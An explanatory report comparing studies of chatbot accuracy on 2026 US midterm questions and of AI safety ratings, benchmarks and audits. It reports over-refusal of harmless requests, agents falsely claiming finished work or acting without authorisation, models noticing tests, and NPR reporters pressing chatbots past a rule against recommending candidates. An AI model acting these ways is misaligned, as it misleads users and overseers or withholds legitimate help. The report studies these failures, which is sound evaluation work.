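The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, a startup whose chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 3,136 prompts on politics, the economy, health care and other news. AI judges graded the 12,542 answers for factual accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources. Forum AI had adjusted these judges until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed at least one of these criteria, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

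The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, asked more practical questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). For each of ten states, the team wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones based on disputed claims. They put these to six models in English and Spanish, producing 2,400 answers. The researchers first wrote a full answer to every ordinary question from official sources. An AI model compared the chatbots' answers with these and flagged possible faults, and seven analysts decided the marks. In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate.

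For *AI and Elections* (2026), the nonprofit States United tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI Overviews in Google's search results. In autumn 2025 it asked how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were, and found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026 it asked a longer list of questions and found no errors in 402 answers.

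Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), also a nonprofit, commissioned the largest study from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by IFPG's founder (Gardner, 2026), gives interim results from 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate.

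| | Forum AI | de la Fuente and colleagues | States United | Gardner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Forum AI, a startup | ISD, a nonprofit | States United, a nonprofit | IFPG, a nonprofit |
| Dates of testing | Several months up to May 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | September–October 2025; January–February 2026 | Up to October 2026 |
| Assistants | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Meta AI | ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Overviews, Google AI Mode |
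| Product or API | Not given in the announcement | API, except for Meta AI | Product | Partly API |
| Questions | 3,136 on all kinds of news, from its own benchmark | 200 in each language, written with advice from election officials | Three types, then eight, written by the researchers | Google autocomplete suggestions, plus attack lines against candidates |
| What counts as failure | Factual error, partisan lean or poor source | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | Any claim that official sources contradict | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact |
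| Graders | AI judges | Analysts, after a first pass by AI | Researchers | Not given in the announcement |
| Headline rate | 90% of election answers | 29% of ordinary answers in English | 6.9% and 8.2%, then 0% | 13.9% of voting-logistics answers |
| Accuracy ranking, best first | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok (all topics) | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek, Meta AI | A tie at 0% | ChatGPT ahead of Copilot, Copilot ahead of Claude; no separate rates for the rest |

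### How much the definition of failure explains

Forum AI's failure rate depended heavily on what counted as a failure. The same election answers failed 90% of the time on its broad measure and 36% of the time on facts alone. The broad measure would fail a correct answer for citing *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run tabloid, as Claude did when asked what form of government the United States has. It would also fail an answer for taking sides. When given the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy", ChatGPT agreed with each in turn. That is a real fault, but it does not affect someone who wants to know which ID to bring to the polls.

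The published rates do not fully explain the 90%. Across all topics, nearly a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. Adding these to the 36% with factual errors gives at most about 76%, and only if no answer had two faults. Either the election answers were much worse than the rest on neutrality or state media, or Forum AI also failed answers for citing other kinds of sources. More than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or an investment bank, which Forum AI calls a risk but not automatically a problem.

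When an answer fails overall for failing any one of three checks, the judges' mistakes also add up. If each check wrongly failed 5% of flawless answers, and the mistakes were independent, about 14% of flawless answers would fail at least one check.

In the ISD study, 29% of the English answers failed, with 16% incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate (figures are rounded). Counting only the outdated and inaccurate answers lowers the failure rate to 12%. The incomplete answers still matter, because the analysts were supposed to use that label when an omission could lead to a missed deadline or a rejected ballot. For example, Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked directly about the number, the models mentioned this fallback in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader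 questions about postal voting, they mentioned the number nine times and the fallback only four times.

A stricter definition would have changed the result from States United just as much. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left somebody out 88.9% of the time, but the researchers counted this as incompleteness, not error. Thania Sanchez of States United told CyberScoop, in *AI is getting better at election facts*, that a voter who sees only the Republican and the Democrat may think nobody else is running. ChatGPT also failed to mention the state's election website in 60.6% of its answers, and States United considers such a referral the most important measure of usefulness to voters. If States United had used that measure for its headline, it would have reported a failure rate of 61% for ChatGPT instead of zero.

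When only factual errors count as failures, the four rates are 36%, 12%, 13.9% and zero. The gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 90 percentage points to 36, so the definition of failure accounts for about 60% of the original gap.

### What remains when only facts count

Some of the answers counted in the zero contained almost nothing that could be wrong. Around 2 February 2026, Google began replacing its written summaries for election questions with a bare list of links. All 79 answers that States United collected through one Google account were lists like this, as were many of the other Google answers.

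Chance probably does not explain the rest. When a tester finds no errors in *n* independent answers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*. Even if only 200 of the 402 answers contained any text, the true error rate on such questions would probably be below 1.5%.

States United asked easier questions than ISD, though, such as when the general election was. ISD asked how long an Arizona voter has to correct a signature that does not match, and every model except Gemini answered five business days, but the 2026 rule is five calendar days. In Pennsylvania, all six models warned in at least one language that officials could reject a postal ballot just because its envelope had a missing or wrong date, although a court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because the rules had recently changed or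 were in dispute, so their error rate is probably higher than a national one would be.

Forum AI's 36% is high partly because its questions covered more topics. It lists Iran, the economy and AI as relevant to voters, along with election procedures. It also fails a whole answer for one wrong date, number or attribution. In one case, Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. If a typical answer held ten checkable claims, errors in 4.4% of claims would be enough to make 36% of answers fail.

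The two middle figures, 12% and 13.9%, are close partly by coincidence, because different assistants made the errors. In the ISD study, DeepSeek relied on past election cycles in 20% of its English answers, or about 30 of 150. All six models together gave about 54 outdated answers, so more than half came from DeepSeek, which none of the other studies tested. In the IFPG study, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. An average over several assistants depends heavily on which ones the tester included.

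The two studies also differ on how much harm the errors could do. Gardner reports errors in 13.9% of answers, but fewer than half of those, 5.9% of all answers, could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. De la Fuente and colleagues treat their whole 12% as potentially harmful, before counting any incomplete answers.

### Whether any ranking repeats

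Comparing the results for each assistant removes much of the remaining disagreement.

| Assistant | Forum AI: any factual error, all topics | de la Fuente and colleagues: incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, English | Gardner: outdated or inaccurate, voting questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 9% | 11% | about 10% |
| Gemini | 25% | 16% | no separate rate |
| Claude | 41% | 36% | about 33% |
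| Grok | 43% | 34% | not tested |
| Copilot | not tested | not tested | about 25% |

ChatGPT did better than Claude in all three studies, each time by more than 20 points. Even in the ISD study, which asked each model only 150 ordinary questions in English, the 25-point gap is more than five times its standard error. This result is much more consistent than any ranking from the 2025 tests by broadcasters, Which? and NewsGuard.

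The rest of the order is less certain. Gemini did better than Claude and Grok in both studies that published rates for all of them. Forum AI put ChatGPT well ahead of Gemini, but the five-point gap between them in the ISD study could be due to chance. Grok's two-point lead over Claude could be due to chance too.

ChatGPT may not have been the best in IFPG's study either. The average error rate was 13.9%, so if all seven products gave the same number of answers about voting, their error rates add up to about 97 percentage points. Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT account for about 68 of those points, which leaves an average of roughly 7% for Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two search products.

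The middle column of the table also counts incomplete answers, so it does not show that Claude stated wrong facts a third of the time in ISD's test. For that to be true, Claude would have had to give about 50 of the roughly 108 wrong or outdated answers from all six models. It probably left out information more often than it got facts wrong. ISD also tested the free version of Claude, which ran on Sonnet 4.6, and a paying customer might have used a stronger model.

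The ranking changes again for questions about false claims. On ISD's leading questions, such as whether voting machines in Ohio switched votes in 2020, Grok refuted every claim, while Gemini answered ambiguously 18% of the time. NewsGuard's 2025 test, which also used false claims, put Claude first. An assistant that does well on a well-known conspiracy theory can still get a county's deadline wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their good results may not extend to new or local rumours, which fact-checkers cover less.

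Spanish speakers also got worse service in two of the studies. In ISD's study, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and all six models did worse in Spanish. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. IFPG used only four questions in three states for this comparison. But the two studies measured different failures in mostly different products, which makes a general weakness in Spanish more plausible.

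### NPR's personas and the companies' replies

On 2 November, the day before the election, NPR published a test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) says NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative opposed to gun regulations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI all declined at first. The reporters then added pressure, for example by claiming to be in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider, but none gave the independent a list.

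OpenAI replied that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to use the result to estimate how often voters receive such lists. It is a weaker defence of the safeguard, because being in a hurry is an ordinary thing to tell a chatbot. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists political neutrality among the company's aims. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

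NPR's result cannot be compared with the error rates, because a list of candidates who oppose gun regulations may be entirely accurate and useful to a voter. OpenAI's reply does not apply to ChatGPT's one-in-ten error rate, since IFPG took the questions behind that rate from people's ordinary searches.

Anthropic also reported that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about one in 10,000 US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. The company said Claude had framed its lists as responses to the criteria in NPR's prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's instructions on its website to handle such requests better.

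Anthropic objected to the accuracy results because IFPG had done part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them comparable. VOA reported that Meta raised the same objection in 2024, after researchers tested its Llama 2 model through an API instead of testing the public Meta AI product.

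IFPG's answer would be more convincing if it included the number of questions and the two error rates. The setup could also matter, because only a third of the answers without citations in the ISD study were complete. The model had probably not searched the web for those answers. If Claude searches more readily on its website, it may do better there. The website also shows a banner that directs people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service, but the banner would not correct a wrong answer. In one of IFPG's examples, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

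The API objection may also make the agreement between the studies less convincing, since ISD reached Claude through an API too. If using the API puts Claude at a particular disadvantage, both studies would have exaggerated its errors in the same way.

The other replies did not address particular errors. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Meta said it had spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over ten years. SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond. When Forum AI published its results in May, Anthropic asked to see the underlying data and said it trains Claude to be even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The other three companies did not comment.

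### What shared questions and same-day runs would have settled

The effect of the definitions would have been the easiest to measure. ISD published all its questions and offers the answers to researchers on request. Forum AI could run its judges on those answers, and States United could mark them by its own rules, without asking any assistant a new question. If the failure rate on the same answers rose from 29% to near 90%, the testers' standards would explain the difference. A rate that stayed near 29% would mean the cause had to be the questions or the assistants.

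Running the tests on the same day would have removed two other sources of disagreement, changes in the correct answers and changes in the assistants. In early 2026, Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July, so "4 August" was right during States United's first round and wrong during ISD's. Google switched from summaries to links midway through States United's second round, and the summaries came back on some days before disappearing again. Answers can also change with the news, even when the product stays the same. Fortune (2025) reports on a study of chatbots during the 2024 campaign, in which Joe Biden's scores for almost every adjective except "incompetent" fell after Kamala Harris replaced him as the candidate.

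Shared questions also make it easier to tell two assistants apart. Suppose one assistant gets 40 of 400 questions wrong and another gets 60 of 400 wrong. If they answered different questions of equal difficulty, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred between equally good assistants. If they answered the same questions and 30 of the errors fell on the same ones, the first assistant alone missed 10 questions and the second alone missed 30. Between equally good assistants, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand times. Such comparisons were possible among the assistants within each of the four studies, but not across studies.

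Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put the same BBC news questions to all six chatbots each day, which shows that this design is practical. Grok 4 got 95.0% right, just behind Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%, as Stanford HAI reports. Three months later, Grok came last in Forum AI's accuracy ranking. The BBC test used multiple-choice questions about single facts, so the difference may come from the format, the topics or the version of Grok. Giving both sets of questions to the same chatbots on the same day would have narrowed down the cause.

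A same-day test would also have needed to put every question through both the API and the website several times, since ISD asked each question only once per model. It still would not have settled which questions best represent what voters ask, or how serious an omission has to be to count as a failure. Tests on clean accounts also would not show what a person with months of saved conversations sees. Researchers at MIT built the LLM Election Observatory to follow chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). They told Hsu, for *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy because they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously.

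## Comparing safety: grades for companies and tests of behaviour

An assistant's safety is harder to check than its answers about the midterms, because there is no official answer to look up, as there is for a registration deadline, and the worst failures are rare. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 1,000 dangerous ones, yet a tester who ran 10,000 conversations would have a 90% chance of seeing none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Testers therefore try to provoke failures. This can show which assistant is easier to push into failing, but not how often either one does harm in ordinary use.

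Whether an answer is harmful also depends on the user. Knowing the maximum dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse but dangerous to someone considering suicide, and the assistant often can't tell which of them is asking. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so there is no agreed correct answer to test against when the question is whether an assistant should discuss sex with a 16-year-old or help an army choose targets.

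### Expert grades for companies

One way to avoid these problems is to grade the companies instead of their products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains: testing for dangerous abilities, current harms, written safety frameworks, plans for controlling far more powerful AI ("existential safety"), governance, and openness.

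The experts graded only the domains they knew and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute turned the letter grades into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B), averaged them within each domain and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), each with a C. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

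OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition and missed a C+ in this one by 0.02. If all seven experts had graded every domain, OpenAI would have received 42 marks, and raising three or four of them by one step would have kept its old grade. The drop is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse. Meta's distance from the top three is much harder to explain by a few marks. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

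The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. In the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) answered. xAI did not answer in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering helps a company's grade directly, because it is one of the ten indicators of openness, and it also gives the experts evidence they would otherwise lack. But Anthropic came first in July 2025 without answering, so a company that publishes a lot can still do well. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

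The Future of Life Institute's graders are independent of the companies, but its index is not neutral about how the companies should behave. Some of the indicators involve contested policy. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that thinks such a ban would be a mistake can lose marks for saying so. The institute chose volunteer experts without conflicts of interest as graders, but one of them leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute also says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

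Military work is another example. The experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about the company's possible role, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He said the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny US allegations that they have ties to China's military.

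Companies have said little about the grades. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported on the December edition, which found major companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards". Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI disputed a particular grade. Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep improving safety as its models became more capable, and xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automated message.

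### Why a good policy grade does not show a safe product

Only the current harms domain focuses on what the products do, and it makes up a sixth of the overall grade. Only four of its nine indicators are safety benchmarks. The others include watermarking, privacy and military use. Meta came fourth overall but got a D- for current harms, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both got a C-.

A company can also follow a good policy that has nothing to do with the harm in question. Safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Even a perfect plan for preventing bioweapons would not show how ChatGPT responds to a distressed teenager. OpenAI led the domain for testing dangerous abilities, yet the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing it and alleges that it removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. The court has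 to decide whether that is true.

Companies can change their policies, too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

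The grades do not certify how safely individual models perform, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Nor does a failing grade prove that a product is dangerous. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, which is a good reason to fail it on frameworks but reveals little about the safety of its answers. The grades are most useful to an organisation that will depend on a vendor for years and wants to know how the vendor would handle a serious incident.

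### AILuminate and its reference models

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities, tests assistants' behaviour directly. Its benchmark, AILuminate, covers twelve hazards. According to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, they include physical harms, such as violent crime and self-harm, and non-physical ones, such as hate speech and breaches of privacy. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts in each language, and MLCommons publishes another 12,000 for practice. A group of AI models judges which answers break the rules.

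A system's grade depends on how it compares with a reference. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the reference combines the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The last column of the table shows what each grade would mean if the reference gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts, a figure chosen only for illustration.

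| Grade | Harmful answers compared with the reference | Rate if the reference fails on 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of prompts, whatever the reference does | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times as many | Over 6% |

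Two systems graded "Good" could differ threefold, while systems at 0.9% and 1.1% would get different grades. A system could also drop a grade without changing if the consortium adopted a safer reference. MLCommons warns that "Good" means a risk no higher than the reference's for the hazards tested, not an absence of risk.

The consortium tests models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are also members, so these vendors have a say in the standard used to judge them. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes AILuminate as designed jointly by researchers and industry experts. Involving companies probably makes them more willing to use the results, but it could also discourage the consortium from setting a standard that most of them would fail. The consortium keeps half the prompts private, which limits what a member can gain by training on the test.

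Most large vendors do well. In the first results, which Wired reported in December 2024, Claude got "Very Good", and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got "Good". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists several leading models with one of those two grades. When testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, every model they tried did worse. A school worried about accidental exposure to harmful content might rely on the ordinary grade, but a company opening a chatbot to the public also needs the jailbreak result. MLCommons can also run AILuminate on a model without the finished product's filters, and that grade does not cover the assistant customers use.

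### Ratings for children

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, tests consumer AI products and rates their risk as minimal, moderate, high or unacceptable. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that the nonprofit had rated two versions of Gemini, one for children under 13 and one for teenagers, as high risk. Common Sense Media concluded that both were essentially the adult product with extra safeguards and could still give children unsafe material about sex, drugs and mental health. It had earlier rated Meta AI unacceptable, ChatGPT moderate and Claude minimal.

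Google told TechCrunch that it has specific protections for users under 18 and that the testers seemed to have used features unavailable to those users, though it could not be sure without seeing the questions. That is a fair complaint, because a vendor needs the questions to reproduce and check a result. But Google also admitted that some of Gemini's answers had not worked as intended and said it had added safeguards, which supports at least part of the rating.

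Unlike the AI Safety Index and AILuminate, these ratings take account of the user's age, which also makes them hard to compare with one another. Anthropic offers Claude only to adults, so its low risk rating doesn't mean it is suitable for a ten-year-old. Parents should also know that Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2024, although nothing suggests that this helped ChatGPT's rating.

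### Conversations under pressure

A model that refuses a harmful request may still give in when the user argues. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested this with 904 scenarios and 24 models. Both work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Their scenarios cover 37 behaviours, such as honesty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. In one, a user presents a business plan with flawed finances and claims experience at a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism despite the claimed experience. In many scenarios, the user pushes harder if the model starts to waver.

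Claude Opus 4.5 judged the conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more was a pass. It was also one of the models tested, and it came second with 89.9%, behind another Claude model with 90.0%. To check for favouritism, the researchers had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 conversations. Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* reports that these judges scored the Claude models 0.39 points higher than the others, compared with 0.34 when Claude was the judge. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on Claude favouring Claude models.

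The pass rates are less reliable. As a judge, GPT-5.2 gave an average score of 3.43, while Claude gave 4.06, so GPT-5.2 would have passed fewer answers from every company. People who scored 50 of the conversations mostly agreed with Claude's scores (a correlation of 0.84), but they often gave different reasons. Buyers can have some confidence in the order of the models, but "90%" is not a reliable estimate of the share of difficult conversations that Claude will handle safely.

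Models from the same company differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 87.1% of the scenarios, while its older GPT-4o passed 64.0%, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-5.2 and Google's best model. The models' scores varied most on protecting privacy, where averages ranged from 1.22 for Mistral Large 3 to a perfect 5.00 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A single grade for a company, or even for a model, hides differences of this size.

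### Records of real use

A model may recognise a staged scenario as a test. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, avoids this problem by using real sessions from people who use Arena's Agent Mode for their own purposes. It ranks 27 models using more than 90,000 agent sessions, in which a model carries out a task with tools instead of just answering. Arena looks for actions the user did not authorise, false attribution, and false claims to have finished the work.

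Each model has about 3,300 sessions on average, which is plenty for measuring common failures. If a model falsely claimed to have finished in 5% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.3% to 5.7%. But 3,300 sessions are far too few for comparing rare failures. At a rate of one in 1,000, a model would fail about three times, and an equally safe rival might easily fail once or six times. Such an index can therefore help someone choose an agent that reports its work honestly, but it can't show which agent is least likely to do something disastrous.

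Someone also has to decide which failures are serious. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study of real sessions, an AI judge marked misbehaviour as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse.

Real use also makes comparisons less fair, because people may give harder or riskier jobs to the models they trust most, which could make those models look worse. Arena can adjust for the type of task, but only where its records capture the difference. It also sells evaluation services to the companies it ranks, though members of the public decide the results of its votes, not of this index.

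### Where the orders clash

The table puts the companies side by side. For Petrova and Burden's study it shows each company's best model.

| Company | AI Safety Index: overall | AI Safety Index: current harms | Petrova and Burden: scenarios passed | Common Sense Media, 2025: risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 90% | Minimal |
| OpenAI | C | C | 87% | Moderate |
| Google | C | C | 71% | High (versions for minors) |
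| Meta | D+ | D- | 57% | Unacceptable |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | not tested | no rating cited |
| Alibaba | D- | C- | 66% | no rating cited |
| xAI | F | F | 67% | no rating cited |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 66% | no rating cited |
| Mistral | F | F | 49% | no rating cited |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three in both the index and the scenario study, and Mistral is last in both. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.79 across the eight companies that appear in both. The agreement at the top is better evidence than either ranking alone, because the index is based mostly on documents and the scenario study tested models. The two are not completely independent, however, since companies with large safety teams have the staff to both write policies and train models carefully.

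The middle of the order nearly reverses in the scenarios. Meta leads xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on the index but trails all three in the scenarios by at least eight points. With 904 scenarios, each pass rate has a margin of about three points either way, so Meta's result is unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point differences among the other three are within that margin. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and answered the survey, which helped its grade but could not affect Llama 4's responses in the scenarios.

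xAI's case is different. The index failed it on current harms partly because people had reportedly used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to "undress" people in photographs. Petrova and Burden tested conversations, so Grok's 67% reflects none of this. A company deciding whether to use Grok for text might give the scenario result more weight, but a parent would be right to care more about the images.

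A third ranking, *EuroSafeAI's Research Output*, makes the companies look even closer. It scores models against standards drawn from EU law and European human rights cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 73 out of 100, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.20 score 71 each. The companies behind those models got a C and two Fs on the AI Safety Index.

### Safety scores that track capability

More capable models tend to score higher on safety tests, and sometimes the tests measure little besides capability. A truthfulness benchmark, for instance, may reward a model mainly for knowing more facts. Petrova and Burden cite earlier work that found this problem with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. By contrast, scores on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tempt models to behave unethically, fell as capability rose. Researchers call it "safetywashing" when a company presents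 a gain in capability as progress on safety.

Petrova and Burden compared a general safety score with an index of capability for 19 of their own models and found a correlation of 0.72. Capability therefore accounts for about half of the variation in safety scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52). With only 19 models, this estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, which would put capability's share anywhere between 15% and 80%.

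The correlation does not show why capability and safety scores rise together. A more capable model may better understand what a distressed user needs, or it may be better at working out what the test rewards. The richest companies may also spend more on both capability and safety. Buyers benefit from safer answers whatever the cause, but the cause matters more when a vendor cites the score as proof of its safety work or when a buyer gives the model new powers. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but those it makes may do more damage.

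### What refusals cost

AILuminate counts harmful answers, so a system can improve its grade by refusing more often, even if many of the requests it refuses are harmless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it affects people with ordinary reasons for asking about sensitive subjects, such as a novelist researching a poisoning or a nurse checking an overdose.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 50 are harmful. A cautious assistant refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. A more permissive assistant refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

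| | Cautious assistant | Permissive assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests answered | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused | about 100 | about 10 |
| Score on a test of harmful requests only | 98% | 90% |

The cautious assistant prevents four harmful answers and turns away about 90 more people who meant no harm. That is a good trade if the four answers would help someone make a weapon, but not if they are rude jokes. The test score is the same in both cases. It also doesn't measure what happens after a refusal, when someone in an emergency may turn to a worse source.

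Prolific states that the ideal is "appropriate calibration, not maximum refusal", and its judge gives full marks only to answers that are both helpful and appropriate. This reduces the reward for refusing everything, but most of Prolific's scenarios test how a model behaves under pressure, while people mostly ask assistants ordinary questions. Refusals can greatly hinder legitimate work, as Vals AI's test of Claude Fable 5 on science questions showed. A hospital or laboratory comparing assistants would need to know how often each one answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, measured on requests like those its own staff make.

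## Auditors with inside access and government testers

A hospital can give an assistant its own requests and count the refusals, but it can't learn from outside how often the assistant misled staff at other hospitals last month, whether the vendor has since changed the model, or what incidents the vendor has recorded. That information is in the vendor's records, which a tester can see only with the vendor's permission or a legal power. Several organisations had some inside access in 2026, but they used it mainly to study cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems rather than everyday mistakes.

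### What each level of access can show

Besides the consumer product and the API, a company can let testers use a pre-release version of a model, or a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse requests. It can also let them see its internal records and talk to its staff.

| What the tester can reach | What it can reveal | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer product | How often the assistant is wrong on the chosen questions, as customers see it | Why it errs, and which model answered |
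| API | How the model does on many more questions, with fixed settings | Whether the result holds for the product |
| Early or helpful-only version | What the model is able to do, including things the product refuses | How often customers could get it to do them |
| Written reasoning and internal records | Whether the model noticed a test, and what went wrong in real use | Whether the records are complete |
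| Staff | Whether the company follows its written policies | Whether staff feel free to speak |

Testers with deeper access do not always learn more about the product. A tester who is given just a helpful-only version cannot learn how often the finished assistant refuses. The consumer product is the right thing to test when measuring how often an assistant gets facts wrong. Journalists needed no other access to find assistants naming a dead pope as the current one.

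Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside queries work less well for finding failures that are rare or concealed. A tester limited to sending questions and reading answers finds only the failures those questions happen to trigger. With access to the model's internal workings, the tester can search for failures systematically, or retrain the model slightly to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Documents about the training data and earlier tests help the tester decide where to look.

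An auditor with inside access could also answer some questions that matter to consumers. If an assistant's everyday error rate were 5%, the auditor could estimate it to within half a percentage point from a random sample of 10,000 real conversations. No outside test can produce such a figure, though privacy would be an obstacle and people would still disagree about what counts as an error. The same auditor could check whether the website and the API run the same model.

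In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine whole companies instead of single models. In their proposal, an audit verifies a company's safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such an audit would cover the AI systems the company uses internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels", with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. According to The Decoder, Level 1 is roughly today's practice of limited testing with restricted access, and Level 4 is "treaty-grade". The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced models, which would mainly affect those that now allow no outside testing.

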